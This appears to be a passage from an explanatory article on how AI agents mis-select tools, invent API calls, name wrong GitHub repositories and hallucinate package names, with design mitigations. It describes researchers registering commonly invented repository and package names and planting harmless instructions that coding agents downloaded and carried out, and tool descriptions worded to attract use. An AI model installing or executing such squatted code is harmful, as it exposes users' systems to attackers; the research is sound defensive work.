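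The longer list must have made the model fail on requests it could handle before, because fewer lucky guesses cannot explain this drop. If the model guessed evenly among the tools, an error rate of 1.6% with 10 tools means it guessed on about 1.8% of the requests. Guessing on the same share of requests with 100 tools would produce an error rate of about 1.8%, but the actual rate was 11.8%.

Other studies find lower accuracy with longer lists. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy drops 10 to 16 points when a model sees 100 candidates instead of 10. Microsoft cites research in which large sets of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85%, and quotes OpenAI's advice to offer fewer than 20 tools at once. These results mostly concern older or smaller models. Newer ones are much better at picking one of several near-identical items from a long prompt, so the effect is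 probably smaller for them.

A longer list also means more text, which can lower accuracy by itself. *The 99% Success Paradox* describes a case in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. The tasks may also differ between short and long lists. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which tests agents that operate a computer, accuracy fell sharply as more tools became available, but the tasks with many tools were also more complex and often required combining several tools.

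Similar tools cause errors too. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes evidence that accuracy fell as catalogues grew, and separate work by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor in which it fell after they added tools with similar meanings. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), increasing a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently improve problem-solving and sometimes made it worse. The paper attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, which can push the right tool out of the search results or confuse the model that reads them. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment varied the size of the library and did not test similarity separately.

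In MCP, two tools can have the same name. Microsoft found 775 tools whose names collided with another tool's, about 6% of those it catalogued. The most common shared name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. An agent with two tools called "search" cannot select one by name alone. OpenAI's software for building agents stops with an error in this situation, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name. A prefix removes exact duplicates, but an agent may still confuse names such as web_search, search_web and google_search. Microsoft uses the term *tool-space interference* for tools that work well separately but make an agent less effective when combined.

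Wording affects which tool an agent uses, even when several would do the job equally well. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites research by Faghih and colleagues in which edits to a tool's description increased its use more than tenfold. A tool with a vague but attractive description could therefore draw requests away from a better one.

Researchers could separate the effect of the number of tools from the effect of their similarity by giving an agent catalogues of 20 and 200 tools, each in two versions. One version would include ten tools that closely resemble the right one, and the other would include none. Padding the shorter catalogues with irrelevant text would keep the length the same. If only the number of tools matters, the ten similar tools should make no difference.

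*ToolMATH* (2026), a set of mathematical tasks that require tools, includes part of this design. It varies how similar the wrong tools are and sometimes removes the right one. It also counts invented tools, wrong choices among real tools and wrong parameters as separate failures. When the researchers added wrong tools or removed the right ones, choosing the wrong tool became linked to a wider range of other errors. A test that scores only the final answer would not show this.

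### Calls to rarely used functions

Programmers use cloud services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's through an *API*, a set of functions that one program makes available to others. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a test with 622 tasks that each require one such function. They counted how often each function appeared in a large public collection of code, then checked whether a model's call had the right name and an acceptable set of parameters.

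GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 94% of the functions that appeared more than 100 times, but for only 39% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. All the functions came from the same two companies, and Jain and colleagues included simple and complex ones at each level of frequency, so the gap is good evidence that exposure has an effect. Some of the invalid calls used functions that do not exist, while others used real functions that do something else, or the right function with the wrong parameters.

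Jain and colleagues then gave the model documentation from a search they had set to find the right function only half the time.

| GPT-4o's valid calls | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 94% | 79% | 39% |
| Documentation every time | 55% | 53% | 48% |
| Documentation only when needed | 94% | 82% | 55% |

Poor search results helped with rare functions but badly disrupted calls that the model would otherwise have written correctly. In the last row, the system supplied documentation only if the model's first attempt called a function that did not exist, or if the model had given any part of the function's name a probability below 80%. This avoided the damage to common functions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

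Finding the right name solves only part of the problem. StarCoder2-3B, a small model, wrote valid calls 42% of the time without help, 53% when the prompt included the right function's name, and 87% when it also listed the function's parameters. For this model, most of the errors that remained once it had the name must have been in the parameters, and checking that the function exists cannot catch those.

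### Repositories with the wrong owner

A repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has a name made up of its owner's account name and a title. People often remember only the title. When a user asks an agent to download a repository by title, the agent has to supply the account name, which may have nothing to do with the project.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the download commands of ten popular repositories from 2025 and five very popular ones from 2013 to 2018. Without search, the models gave the wrong repository in 92.4% of requests for the recent repositories and 0.9% of requests for the old ones. All 15 repositories are in the same namespace, so its overall size cannot explain the gap. Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, because models got a repository right only if it was older than their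 training cutoff.

About 27% of the answers for recent projects named an account that did not exist. The download would normally fail, but a stranger could register the account and publish something harmful there. Other answers named the wrong account, but a real one. In that case the download fails unless the account has a repository with the requested title, in which case the agent silently downloads the wrong code.

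Web search prevented most of these errors. In 1,381 usable runs of the coding assistant Cursor CLI, the agent chose the right repository 93.4% of the time when it had searched and 0.9% of the time when it had not. The agent decided whether to search, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the gap is too large for easier requests to be the main explanation.

Whether the models searched depended heavily on the wording. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when told to "clone" a repository, but in 2% when asked to print the command for doing so. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 21% and 49%. Search also failed about half the time for one project with a title similar or identical to those of other projects, so such titles can still cause errors after a lookup.

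Spira and colleagues tested whether agents would act on a wrong name by registering a repository name that models often invented and putting harmless test instructions in the repository. Six coding assistants downloaded it in 35% to 100% of trials and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of all trials.

The same study tested ClawHub, a marketplace for *skills*, which are add-ons for personal assistants. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to install each of 14 skills ten times. In 127 of the 140 trials, it chose a name that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked skills whose names were easy to get wrong, so this error rate is not typical. Many of the skills had a title on the marketplace's page that differed from the registered name, so an agent that followed the title exactly would still write a name that did not exist.

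### Invented packages that agents tried to install

Agents can also pick up invented names from documents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the invented name react-codeshift to a set of skill files that a language model wrote in October 2025. The name looks like a mixture of two real npm package names, jscodeshift and react-codemod, which is the kind of error that interference between names should produce. People copied the files without checking them, and the name spread to 237 repositories.

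Until January 2026, any attempt to install the package would have failed because nobody had published it. Eriksen then registered the name and published an empty package to keep attackers from using it. Automated scanners account for most downloads on the first day, but the package continued to receive one to four downloads a day after that. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files, though the download counts alone cannot confirm that.

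Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a case with stronger evidence that agents were involved. Researchers examined 8,265 files that companies had published to help AI systems use their websites. On 120 sites, these files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that sent a notification when installed.

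The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The reports showed that the programs that started the installations included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Nothing in the agents or the company networks blocked the installations. Models had not necessarily invented the names, since some may have been human errors or packages that their owners had abandoned. An agent that copies a name correctly from its source can therefore still install a package that the source should not have named.

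Checking that a package name exists in the registry does not expose an invented name once somebody has registered it. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, checked four package names that researchers had cited as invented by models, and all four existed on PyPI. One was tabula, which is unrelated to the package that users probably want, tabula-py. In tests on 100 web-development tasks, the security company Trend Micro found that coding agents with live registry checks produced the fewest invented package names, but still produced some.

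### Predictions and design choices

The table separates predictions that experiments have tested from those that follow only from theory or arithmetic.

| Prediction for agents | Measured or inferred | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| More tools lead to more wrong choices | measured, though longer lists also contain more text | show only the tools a task needs |
| Similar tools lead to more wrong choices | measured, but the size of the effect apart from number is unknown | give tools distinct names and merge duplicates |
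| Rarely mentioned names and parameters cause more errors | measured | supply current documentation |
| Looking names up prevents most errors | measured for GitHub repositories | require a lookup before the action |
| Small error rates add up over long tasks | inferred | report failures immediately and clearly |
| Full namespaces turn errors into silent damage | inferred | use sparse identifiers or check digits |

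Software should enforce the lookup, because a small change in wording can determine whether an agent searches. The lookup should also check more than whether the record exists. The customer database, for example, could require the agent to submit the customer's surname along with the record number. If one customer in 1,000 has any given surname, the 950 silent errors would drop to about one, even though the table is just as full. This works only if the surname comes from the user's request, because an agent that reads it from the wrong record will pass the check.

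A check digit is useful where numbers must stay short enough for people to read aloud. Adding one to the customer numbers would cut the silent errors from 950 to about 95, as long as the agent does not calculate the matching digit for a wrong number. Agents should therefore copy the whole number from a lookup.

Actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a volume, require more than a correct identifier. A confirmation step that shows what the identifier refers to could reveal that the agent has chosen the wrong thing. If that step does not reveal the mistake, a delay before permanent deletion gives people time to notice it.

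Designers can also make more guesses valid. Willison quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who built Beads, a command-line tool for agents. Yegge watched which commands agents tried and added them until nearly every guess worked. This raises occupancy, and it suits commands whose intended meaning is obvious from the guess. It would be a poor choice for customer numbers, because a wrong number gives no clue about which customer the agent meant.
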